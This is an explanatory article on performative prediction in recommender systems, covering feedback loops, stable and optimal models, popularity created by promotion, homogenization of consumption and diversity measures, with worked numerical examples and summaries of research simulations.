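# Self-Fulfilling Recommendations: Performative Prediction in Recommender Systems

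## How a prediction can change its own outcome

A recommender system scores items such as videos, songs or products for each user and shows the ones that score highest. The score is usually a prediction of engagement, meaning whatever behaviour the system records and tries to increase, such as clicks, watch time or purchases. Because people mostly choose from what they are shown, a high score also makes the predicted behaviour more likely. Machine learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. A mathematical theory of performative prediction has existed since 2020. It provides a single framework for studying three effects that critics attribute to recommenders, each of which can occur without the others: items become popular because the system recommends them, users' consumption grows more alike, and users' tastes change.

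### The working cycle of a recommender

A recommender system bases its predictions on a log of the user's past behaviour. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves a record of over half a million videos. Once such a record exists, it affects the predictions far more than the user's age or location does.

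Engineers fit a model to the log. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky et al., 2026) describes the model that orders the homepage of the video service Disney+. A daily process turns several months of viewing into hundreds of millions of training examples. A positive example is a title that a profile watched for the first time, and the engineers draw negative examples at random from the catalogue. The model takes a user's recent viewing and a candidate title, and returns a score for whether the user will engage with the title and an estimate of how long they will engage. An earlier stage narrows the catalogue to a set of candidates, which the model then ranks.

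With random negatives, a title that a viewer never saw enters the training data in the same way as one the viewer saw and passed over. Khokher and colleagues considered using the record of what had appeared on screen, but joining it to the viewing log would have taken more work than they had time for.

The cycle starts again with retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data produced under the last one and deploying it. Disney retrains its ranker frequently during the week, and the streaming service Tubi retrains daily on recent interactions, according to *TubiFM* (2026). At the music-streaming service Yandex Music, the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) gives an interval of ten minutes between new sets of model weights and a median of 45 minutes from a listening event to an updated model in production. Yandex tested this model on smart speakers, in a mode where music starts without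 the listener naming an artist, genre or mood, so every play or skip is a reaction to something an earlier model chose. The literature uses the term "feedback loop" for this process, in which recommendations shape choices and those choices become the next training data.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video and the platform therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to click on it and watch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use this example of a self-fulfilling prediction in their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*. They also give an example of a self-negating prediction, in which a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up.

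The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative and widely read economic forecast would change the activity it described, and so invalidate itself. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the opposite case.

A self-fulfilling recommendation is harder to notice than a self-negating forecast. The forecast shows up in the data as an error, and somebody will look for the cause, whereas the recommendation raises the outcome it predicted and so looks correct afterwards.

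### The framework of 2020

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. A model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) incurs a loss ℓ(z; θ) on each data point z, and training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) lets the source depend on the model. In its notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ, and D(·) is the distribution map. For a recommender, D(θ) describes the log that accumulates while that model chooses what people see.

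The natural measure of a model is then its average loss on the data that it brings about itself, the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution, and this double role makes the quantity hard to minimize. Retraining sidesteps the difficulty. It holds the distribution at whatever the last model produced and minimizes only over the θ in the loss:

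θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data its deployment produces would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Neither property implies the other.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit again, and see whether the same model comes back. Certifying that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every other possible model, each on the data that model would have produced. A platform has such data only for the models it has deployed.

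### A click model

To show that the two notions come apart, Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the score that a model assigns. The coin can just as well be a click. Let X = +1 stand for a video in a genre that users favour and X = −1 for a video in another genre, and let the probability of a click be

1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the taste users bring with them. The model has a single parameter θ and predicts a click probability of 1/2 + θX. The last term is performative because a higher prediction gives the video a better place on the screen, which brings it more clicks.

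Take μ = ε = 0.2. With no influence from the model, users would click on 70% of the videos in the favoured genre and 30% of the others. With influence, each rise of 0.1 in the predicted probability adds 0.02 to the actual one. This ratio of outcome to prediction is the feedback strength b, and in the click model it equals ε. (Real rates are far lower. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.)

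A developer who ignores feedback and trains on clicks from before the model had any influence gets θ = 0.2. The model then predicts 0.7 for the favoured genre, but the actual rate once it is running is 0.74. Retraining on those clicks gives θ = 0.24, and the next round gives 0.248. Each new θ is 0.2 plus a fifth of the old one, so θ converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the model predicts 0.75 for the favoured genre, which matches the actual rate.

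Nothing is wrong with this model by the usual standards, even though recommendation supplies five of the 75 percentage points. We cannot detect this effect from the model's logs, because users with a native click rate of 75% whom recommendations did not influence at all would produce the same logs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at such a point never contradict the model. To tell the two populations apart, we would need data gathered under a different θ.

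The stable model also does not have the lowest loss. Under squared loss, the performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted clicks, favoured genre | Actual clicks, favoured genre | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

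The optimal model is the worse calibrated of the last two. It overstates clicks on the favoured genre by almost seven points, but it has the lower loss because its exaggeration makes behaviour a little easier to predict. Even a perfect forecast of an event with probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 1/2 and shrinks toward the extremes. The exaggeration moves the click probability from 0.75 to 0.767 for the favoured genre and from 0.25 to 0.233 for the other. This reduces the error that even a perfect forecast would have by 0.0086, which is more than the 0.0044 that the exaggeration adds.

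Lowering prediction loss by moving outcomes, instead of by predicting them better, is *steering*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate it from learning with a simple identity. Let φ be the model now running and θ a candidate to replace it, and write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on data from D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how well the candidate fits people as they behave now. The bracket measures how much that fit improves or worsens because people will behave differently under the candidate. For a move from the stable model to the optimal one, the first term is 0.1944, so the optimal model fits current behaviour worse than the stable model, which scores 0.1875. The bracket is −0.0111, which brings the optimal model's total to 0.1833, better than the stable model's score.

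Plain retraining never reaches this improvement because each round takes the current data as given. In the click model, the process stops at 0.25. Steering requires a procedure that compares models by what happens after deployment. A live A/B test, which gives different models to randomly chosen groups of users, does roughly this. Tubi and Yandex both use such tests, although they judge the results by viewing time and active users rather than prediction loss. A platform with these targets has a more direct reason to change users' behaviour than the platform in the click model.

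### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining is certain to converge. It involves three constants.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model moves:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖₂ for any two models θ and θ′.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions were piles of soil, it would be the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times the distance it travels. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes when either the data point or the parameters change. The third constant, γ, measures strong convexity. As a function of θ, the loss must curve upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ, which gives it a single lowest point.

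If ε < γ/β, retraining converges from any starting point to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If the deployed model changes by Δ, the data move by at most εΔ, so the slope of the average loss shifts by at most βεΔ. Because the curvature is at least γ, this shift moves the lowest point by at most βεΔ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining therefore shrinks the differences between models toward zero. In the click model, β and γ both equal 2, so the threshold for ε is 1, and ε = 0.2 is well below it. Starting from θ = 0, the distance to the stable point is 0.25, then 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 after successive rounds, a fivefold reduction each time, which equals the bound.

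A second theorem bounds the distance between stable and optimal models. If the loss is strongly convex, and the loss on a single data point changes by at most L_z per unit the point moves, then every stable model lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimal one. The two are therefore nearly the same when feedback is weak. The bound can be loose, as in the click model with θ kept between 0 and 1, where the bound is 0.4 and the true gap is 0.083.

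Another example from the same paper shows that some limit on sensitivity is unavoidable. Suppose the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1 that predicts an outcome Y under squared loss. If θ is 1/2 or more, Y is 0; if θ is less than 1/2, Y is 1. For example, θ could be the forecast chance that a road will be clear, where drivers crowd onto the road whenever the forecast is at least 1/2. A model trained on the empty road predicts 1, and the road jams. The next model, trained on the jammed road, predicts 0, so drivers stay away and the road is clear. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and every forecast is off by 1, the largest possible error. No stable model exists. The best available model is θ = 1/2, which is off by 1/2 every time.

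In the road example, the outcome does not respond continuously to the forecast. At θ = 1/2, the smallest change in the forecast flips the outcome, so no finite ε can bound the response. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, had already shown in 1954 that a public forecast of a bounded quantity can come true if the outcome responds to it continuously.

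When predictions are self-fulfilling, retraining can push them further and further upward. Let the outcome be 1 + εθ, again under squared loss, where the threshold for ε is 1. At ε = 1, retraining from 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each forecast raises the outcome enough to justify a higher one. At ε = 1.5, the sequence is 1, 2.5, 4.75. A stable model exists in that case at θ = −2, but retraining moves away from it. Guaranteeing convergence also requires a strongly convex loss. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a linear loss in which retraining oscillates however small ε is.

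In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". The distribution map jumps wherever people act on a threshold, as when doctors treat every patient above a certain risk. A ranked list has a similar cutoff, because an item that falls one place can drop off the screen. Without the restrictions, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find.

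Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by using mixtures of models. The platform draws a model at random from a fixed set, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the pooled data. Stable mixtures always exist, up to an arbitrarily small error. In the road example, an even mix of θ = 1/2 and a θ just below it works. Their algorithm finds a stable mixture with few deployments, which they consider important because a large platform might deploy only a few dozen new models a year. That concern hardly applies to Yandex Music, which deploys new weights every ten minutes. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that suitably regularized retraining can converge even when feedback is strong.

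### Accuracy, welfare and memory

With a loss such as squared error, performative risk measures how well a model predicts, not whether users are better off. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that squared error rewards accuracy regardless of the quality of the outcomes. Their example is the early warning systems that US school districts use to find students at risk of not graduating. If the district helps such a student and the help works, the prediction turns out wrong. A recommender has the reverse problem. If someone clicks on a video only because it is displayed prominently, and then regrets watching it, the predicted click still counts as correct. In the click model, the optimal θ is 0.333 whether users value the favoured genre or wish they watched less of it.

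Changing the loss is not enough by itself, because someone still has to choose an outcome worth increasing. Kim and Perdomo contrast squared error with the loss 1 − y, which ignores the prediction and rewards only the outcome y = 1. If y is a click, minimizing that loss simply maximizes clicks.

The distribution map also has no memory, so a given model must produce the same data whether the platform deploys it on the first day or the thousandth. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the environment reacts to each model "as if it were the first model deployed". In the click model, μ stays at 0.2 however long the recommendations have been running. If the platform stopped acting on its predictions, clicks on the favoured genre would immediately fall from 75% back to 70%. The basic framework can therefore describe a change in what people choose, but it cannot represent users whose tastes carry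 over from one step to the next.

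## Popularity that recommendation creates

A video can become popular on a platform without anyone's taste changing. Suppose a model gives a new video a high score. The platform puts it near the top of the screen, more people see it, and some of them watch. The log records these views, but not how many the video would have had lower on the screen. The next model is trained on that log, where the video has many views, so it scores the video highly again. A video with a low first score is seen by fewer people, gets fewer views, and receives another low score.

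### Appeal and promotion in a model of watch time

Hardt analyses this cycle for a platform that displays a video more prominently the longer it expects people to watch it. Let s be the part of a video's average watch time that does not depend on the model. Hardt calls it the stable signal and suggests that it might represent the video's quality. If the current model predicts f(t) minutes and the feedback strength is b, people watch for s + b·f(t) minutes on average. Under squared loss the best prediction is the average of the data, so retraining gives

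f(t+1) = s + b·f(t).

As in the click model, predictions converge when b is below 1. Here they converge to s/(1 − b), and each round multiplies their distance from this value by b.

If two videos both have s = 2 and b = 0.5, and the initial model predicts 6 minutes for the first and 2 for the second, the predictions for the first run 6, 5, 4.5, 4.25, and those for the second run 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75. Both converge to 4. The initial difference shrinks toward zero, but promotion still raises the watch time of both videos, because people would watch either for only 2 minutes without it. At the stable point, promotion always accounts for a fraction b of the watch time. With b = 0.9, the stable value is ten times s.

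If b is the same for every video, this inflation doesn't change the ranking, since it multiplies every s by the same factor. Hardt concludes that even if display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and item quality for 10%, repeated retraining will eventually rank items by quality. This holds even if the model changes how often each video appears, because the best prediction for a video depends only on how long people watch it. But the proof requires every video to keep some audience, however small, because a video nobody sees produces no data that could correct its score.

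Hardt's equations also show that the ranking can be wrong when feedback differs between videos. Suppose one video has s = 1.5 and b = 0.75, perhaps because it plays automatically when it is near the top. Its watch time settles at 6 minutes, while a video with s = 2 and b = 0.5 settles at 4. The weaker video ranks first, and three quarters of its watch time comes from promotion. Both predictions are accurate, so comparing predicted and actual watch time would not reveal the error in the ranking.

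### Strong feedback and the penalty

When b is 1 or more, plain retraining runs away. Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions. If Y is the actual watch time, training minimizes the average of

(f − Y)² + δf²,

where the engineers choose δ. This divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, so that f(t+1) = (s + b·f(t))/(1 + δ). Retraining then converges whenever b, ignoring its sign, is below 1 + δ, and the limit is s/(1 + δ − b). With δ = 1, a video with s = 2 and b = 1.5 settles at 4.

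The theorem does not guarantee that the limit is accurate. When the model predicts 4 minutes for this video, people watch it for 8, including 6 due to promotion, and retraining will never correct the error. The theorem also does not guarantee a ranking by appeal when feedback is unequal. For the videos with s = 1.5 and s = 2 above, the weaker one ranks higher when δ is below 0.5 and lower when δ is above 0.5. A platform that does not know the feedback strengths cannot tell how large a penalty it needs.

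Hardt also shows how engineers could estimate b for each video from two rounds of retraining. In the sequence 6, 5, 4.5, the second change is half the first, so b is 0.5, and s is 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. The calculation assumes that the video's appeal and feedback strength stay the same between rounds, which is unlikely for a news clip. It also has to be done before the predictions converge, because afterward there are no changes to compare.

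### One top slot, two outcomes

In the watch-time model, a slightly higher prediction brings slightly more watch time. On a real screen, only one item can be at the top, which creates a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo stress that a stable model may not exist with this kind of cutoff. There can also be more than one stable model.

In a hypothetical example, which is not Hardt's, the top slot adds 1 minute to the watch time of whichever item occupies it. Item A has s = 2 and item B has s = 2.2. After each round, the platform gives the slot to the item with the higher predicted watch time.

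| Item in the top slot | Watch time of A | Watch time of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

If A starts on top, the next model predicts 3 minutes for A and 2.2 for B, so A stays on top. B likewise stays on top if it starts there. In both cases the model predicts average watch time exactly, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, and neither does total watch time. The first ranking determines the outcome permanently, even if it reflects only which item the platform added first.

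The head start lasts because the slot has a larger effect than the difference in appeal. If B had s = 3.5, it would beat A even from the lower position and take the slot after one round. We should therefore expect a more appealing item to overcome a bad start only when the difference in appeal is large.

In all these examples s is fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study a loop in which the user's interest itself changes. Each time their simulated user clicks on an item or ignores it, the user's interest in it shifts a little. They call interest degenerate if it strays arbitrarily far from its starting point, and they prove that, under mild conditions, this happens for any item the system keeps showing forever. In their model the changed interest remains even if the platform stops promoting the item, which cannot happen when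 s is fixed. Clicks can rise in either case, so a log of rising clicks is not enough to tell whether interest has changed.

### A music market with inverted charts

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested whether a false head start in popularity lasts. In an online market, 12,207 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw nothing about other people's choices, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's appeal. Others saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Partway through, the researchers reversed the ranking for some groups by swapping the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and second to last, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts.

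For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run. This is partly why the inverted ranking did not persist across the whole market. The inversion also made popularity a weaker reflection of appeal and reduced the total number of downloads. A bad ranking can therefore reduce engagement on a platform, an effect that the two-item example leaves out because its totals are equal.

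This pattern looks more like the single top slot than the watch-time model, where every head start fades. The experiment cannot settle which model fits better, because it ran for a limited time. With b = 0.9, each round closes only a tenth of the gap, so a song on its way back might look stuck. Participants also saw the counts and may have read them as evidence of quality, which cannot happen when a recommender orders a screen without showing any numbers. Salganik and Watts describe their results as "partial and speculative".

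*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, describes how a better option can regain the lead in popularity. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what is best instead. Their choices make the better option somewhat more popular, which gives later people another reason to choose it.

Whether a better song can overcome a low initial share depends on how followers copy others. Suppose 80% of people follow others and 20% always pick the better of two songs. The better song starts with a 10% share. If followers choose each song in proportion to its previous share, the better song's share rises to 28%, 42% and then 54%, and eventually approaches 100%. If followers all pick the current leader, its share rises to 20% and stays there. The first case follows the watch-time equation with b = 0.8, and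 the second matches the single top slot. A ranked list lies somewhere between the two because people look mostly, but not only, at the top.

### How much a position is worth

The size of the position effect decides which of these cases a platform resembles, and researchers can measure it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a general quantity for the purpose. Let z(u) describe what user u does now and z_f(u) what the same user would do if the firm took action f, such as deploying another model. The firm's performative power is

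P = the maximum, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Strictly, P is a supremum, since a largest value need not exist. For a video platform, z(u) could be the hours a viewer spends on one genre, and dist could be the absolute difference between two such numbers of hours. Using this measure does not require defining the market or knowing how the algorithm works. Because P is a supremum, the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on it.

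A firm with little performative power can gain little by steering instead of just predicting. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on past data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible one, where P is the firm's performative power and L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a lower bound for web search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that sometimes changed Google and Bing results before the page became visible. For each query, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The study ran for five months and produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

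On Google, the first result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when swapped with the second. Swapping it with the third reduced its share by 27 percentage points. In every arrangement, the result shown first received the most clicks on average, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. A search engine that reordered its results by clicks alone would tend to keep whichever order it started with. Relevance still affected clicks, since Google's usual first result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

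These figures come from search, and it is hard to say how well they apply to recommendation. Position may matter less in search, because someone who types a query wants a particular thing and may scroll past a poor first result, while someone who opens a video app may accept whatever starts playing. It may also matter more, because searchers may trust that the first result is the best answer. The participants were also people whom the researchers knew or contacted personally. The experiment shows how changing a result's position affects clicks, but not how those clicks would affect later rankings, because the search engines did not retrain on data from a world in which everyone saw the altered order.

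### Restaurants that drop out of the data

Researchers have had to rely on simulation to follow the whole loop over years. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulates where people eat in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. The simulation uses the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents per metropolitan area, taken from 2016 and 2017 phone location data. For each food trip, a recommender offers 20 places within travelling distance that still have room that week, and the resident picks one, with better odds for places with higher scores. The simulated residents have no tastes beyond their past visits, so their tastes cannot change.

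The recommender retrained every week on the previous four months of data, for about three years. In a control run, the same algorithm trained only once. Over the last six months, simulated residents visited none of 21–71% of the venues in the original data when the recommender retrained, compared with 5–30% when it didn't. Retraining accounted for 55–75% of the loss of visited venues under all four algorithms and in all four areas. In Boston, the unvisited share levelled off within weeks in the control run but kept growing with retraining.

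Hardt's theorem excludes this by assumption. A venue with no visits for four months drops out of the training data, so the next model stops recommending it and its score cannot recover. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods were the most likely to go unvisited. The odds were 48% lower in census tracts with one standard deviation more activity.

The percentages describe an extreme case, because in the main runs every resident follows the recommendations on every food trip. They are not forecasts of closures, since "unvisited" means unvisited by the simulated residents, while tens or hundreds of thousands of other people in the data keep going where they really went. The algorithms also learn only from visits. If a platform scored restaurants by cuisine or price as well, it could keep recommending one that had been empty for months, and fewer restaurants would probably go unvisited. The comparison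 with the control run is more convincing than the absolute numbers, because the two runs differ only in retraining.

Weng and colleagues also test a remedy, which they call tail-boost. It leaves the algorithm alone and reorders its output by

(1 − λ) × the algorithm's score + λ × a bonus for unpopularity,

where the bonus shrinks as the number of recent visitors grows. In Boston they chose, for each algorithm, the largest λ they had simulated that cost no more than 15% of its accuracy in predicting past visits. The number of unvisited venues fell by 54–75%. A rival method, which matched the share of less popular venues in each person's list to that person's own history, did almost nothing. Few people had visited many obscure places to begin with, so their lists contained few.

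A platform that judged tail-boost by the usual offline test would reject it. The test uses visits that people made before the recommender existed, so it measures the loss of accuracy but does not count the venues that stay in business in the simulation.

### Separating appeal from promotion

Tail-boost helps a restaurant because few people go there, whether the food is good or bad. A platform can find out which neglected items deserve more attention by randomizing exposure for a small part of its traffic. An item's position then doesn't depend on its score, so differences in how users respond to items in the same position reflect the items' appeal.

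In the two-item example, suppose the platform tosses a coin for each visitor to decide which item gets the top slot. A averages 3 minutes on top and 2 below, and B averages 3.2 and 2.2. Comparing the two items in the same slot gives the difference in their appeal, 0.2 minutes. Comparing the same item in both slots gives the value of the top slot, 1 minute. The ordinary log contains only one row of the table, so neither figure can be calculated from it.

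Measuring small differences between items takes many views. If individual watch times have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, a test with the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 minutes needs about 3,500 views of each item in the same slot. An obscure video may not get that many in its lifetime, though a hit easily will. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends exploring where the model is most uncertain about what a user will like, which makes better use of limited views and gives the system a chance to collect data on neglected items.

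Knowing an item's appeal does not settle how much exposure it should get. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* points out that rankings based only on relevance can narrow exposure even when the predictions are right. If the platform learns that B is better and always puts it on top, a difference of 0.2 minutes in appeal becomes a difference of 1.2 minutes in watch time. Sharing the top place equally between the two items would lower the appeal of the item shown there by an average of 0.1 minutes per visit.

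Random exposure is also less harmless if users' tastes change. Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed five of 100 items at a time. Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly made those interests drift faster, because the noise uncovered items that reinforced themselves more strongly than the ones already shown. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again. Of the five systems compared, purely random recommendation produced the slowest drift, but it didn't stop it. A steady supply of new items, so that no single item had to appear indefinitely, could stop the drift if the recommender explored enough to show them.

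## Whether recommendations make consumption more alike

A recommender will make people's choices more alike if it promotes the same few items to everyone, but it may make them less alike if it promotes different items to different people, even though those items also become more popular. Researchers disagree about which happens in practice, partly because they measure different things.

### Three measures

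Similarity between two users is the overlap in what they have consumed. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both users have consumed by the number that at least one of them has. It is 0 for users with no items in common and 1 for users with identical histories. The average over all pairs of users measures similarity across the whole platform.

Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. The simplest measure is the number of distinct items the person consumes, while others are based on how evenly the person's choices are spread.

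Concentration is how far total consumption gathers on a few items, and the usual measure is the Gini coefficient. If n items have consumption x₁ to xₙ, with mean x̄, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

G is 0 if every item is equally popular and comes close to 1 if one item out of many takes everything.

Three users and three items are enough to show that these quantities can move separately.

| Situation | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Distinct items per user | Average Jaccard index | Gini coefficient |
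|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same two items for all | A, B | A, B | A, B | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| All three items for all | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| One user repeats a favourite | A eight times | B | C | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |

In the second row, users 1 and 2 have each discovered one new item, and user 3 has discovered two. Each user now consumes twice as many different items as before, but all three consume the same ones, and no one consumes C. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed that recommenders can produce this combination, because they lead each person to new products but often lead everyone to the same ones. In the third row, the users consume identical items, but consumption is not concentrated. In the last row, consumption is concentrated, although no two users have any items in common.

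### More alike with the same tastes

The claim that the feedback loop itself makes users more alike goes back to a simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. The simulation has 100 users whose preferences never change. Ten new items arrive at each step, and each user picks one item per step, never the same one twice. Users have a good but imperfect estimate of how much they will like each item. They multiply this estimate by a weight that falls with the item's position in the list, and pick the item with the highest product. An item in tenth place needs an estimate more than six times as high as the first item's to be chosen over it.

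Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. One ranks items by popularity, one by their attributes, one by what a user's social contacts chose, and one by matrix factorization, which infers tastes from patterns in everyone's past choices. The other two, included for comparison, are a random ranking and an ideal one that uses each user's true preferences, which no real system has access to.

In one version, users saw only random new items for 50 steps, and then the recommender trained once and ran for another 50 steps. In the other, it started after ten steps and retrained at every step for the remaining 90. To measure similarity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender and calculated the pair's Jaccard index. They then subtracted the index that the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender, to exclude similarity that comes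 from shared tastes.

After a single round of training, users became slightly more similar than they would have been under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more similar than the ideal recommender did, and the gap kept growing. Their utility, meaning the value to them of the items they chose, did not increase correspondingly. Under all the algorithms, the users who lost the most utility relative to ideal recommendations were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a simplified model of preferences describes them badly.

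Users' preferences did not change in the simulation, so a platform whose users increasingly watch the same videos cannot conclude that their preferences have become more alike.

The comparison between single and repeated training doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the recommender that trained once could recommend only items from the first 50 steps, while the one that trained repeatedly could also recommend newer items. However, a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues suggests that feedback is a cause. When they reweighted the training data to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations, utility rose and similarity fell.

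In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender. Their results were qualitatively similar, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the original ones. The replication did not test whether real users behave like the simulated ones, who never return to anything they have already consumed.

### Two simulated years of shopping and music

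People play the same song and buy the same coffee repeatedly. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) allows for this repetition in a simulation based on the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Over two simulated years, each user made as many choices per day as in the real data.

Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight algorithms, retrained them every month, and varied the adoption rate from 0 to 1. The adoption rate is the probability that a user's choice comes from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise, the user chooses independently from a set in which 40% of the items are popular overall, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are new to the user. For comparison, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that 80% of viewing hours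 on Netflix come from titles on the personalized homepage. The equivalent adoption rate is probably below 0.8, since viewers would have looked for some of those titles anyway.

On Amazon, higher adoption generally meant higher concentration. The increase was largest under the SpectralCF algorithm, where the Gini coefficient at the end of the two years was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. Average similarity between users more than doubled under SpectralCF and two other algorithms, BPR and DCN-V2.

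In an accuracy test before the loop began, these three recommended only 2–7% of the Amazon items, while the other five recommended at least 39%. SpectralCF recommended only about 25 of the 1,448 items, so users who always follow it can hardly avoid becoming alike. The problem could not be seen from accuracy alone. SpectralCF predicted purchases better than ItemKNN, a simpler method that recommends items similar to those a user already has, but ItemKNN covered 61% of the items.

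On Last.fm, full adoption raised similarity by at most about 15%, and similarity fell slightly under ItemKNN. The most popular music gained plays but almost no new listeners, much as in the last row of the table. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to sparser data, since 366 listeners were spread over 9,254 artists. The definition of an item probably matters too. Some Amazon items are as broad as "coffee", so customers who buy different brands would count as having bought the same thing.

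An earlier simulation by the same group, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), also used Amazon purchases and found that the choice of algorithm can reverse the effect. Higher adoption raised similarity by up to 110% under one algorithm and lowered it by up to 33% under another.

### Why individual diversity seems to rise and fall

Individual diversity is harder to interpret. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening clearly more evenly under every algorithm. On Amazon, the differences were small and less consistent. The 2025 study relied on this kind of comparison to conclude that the feedback loop broadens individual consumption. But when Barlacchi and colleagues tracked each adoption rate over time, individual diversity fell in every case, including at zero adoption, when no user followed any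 recommendation.

The two findings are compatible. Higher adoption raises the level of diversity at which users start, and diversity then declines similarly in all the groups. Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent increase in diversity "illusory", which seems too strong. The effect of a recommender is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it over the same period, and the comparison at the end measures that difference. The decline also occurs at zero adoption, so it needs another explanation.

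One likely cause is the rule for independent choices, under which four fifths of the items users consider are hits or past favourites. Habits therefore reinforce themselves even without an algorithm.

The measure may be another cause. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate a Gini coefficient for each user from how many times the user has consumed each item over their whole history. Suppose a customer always alternates between coffee and something they have never bought before. After two purchases, each item has a count of 1 and the coefficient is 0. After 20 purchases, coffee has a count of 10 and ten other items have a count of 1, which gives 0.41. By this measure the customer has become much less diverse, although the habit is the same and the number of different items has grown from two to 11.

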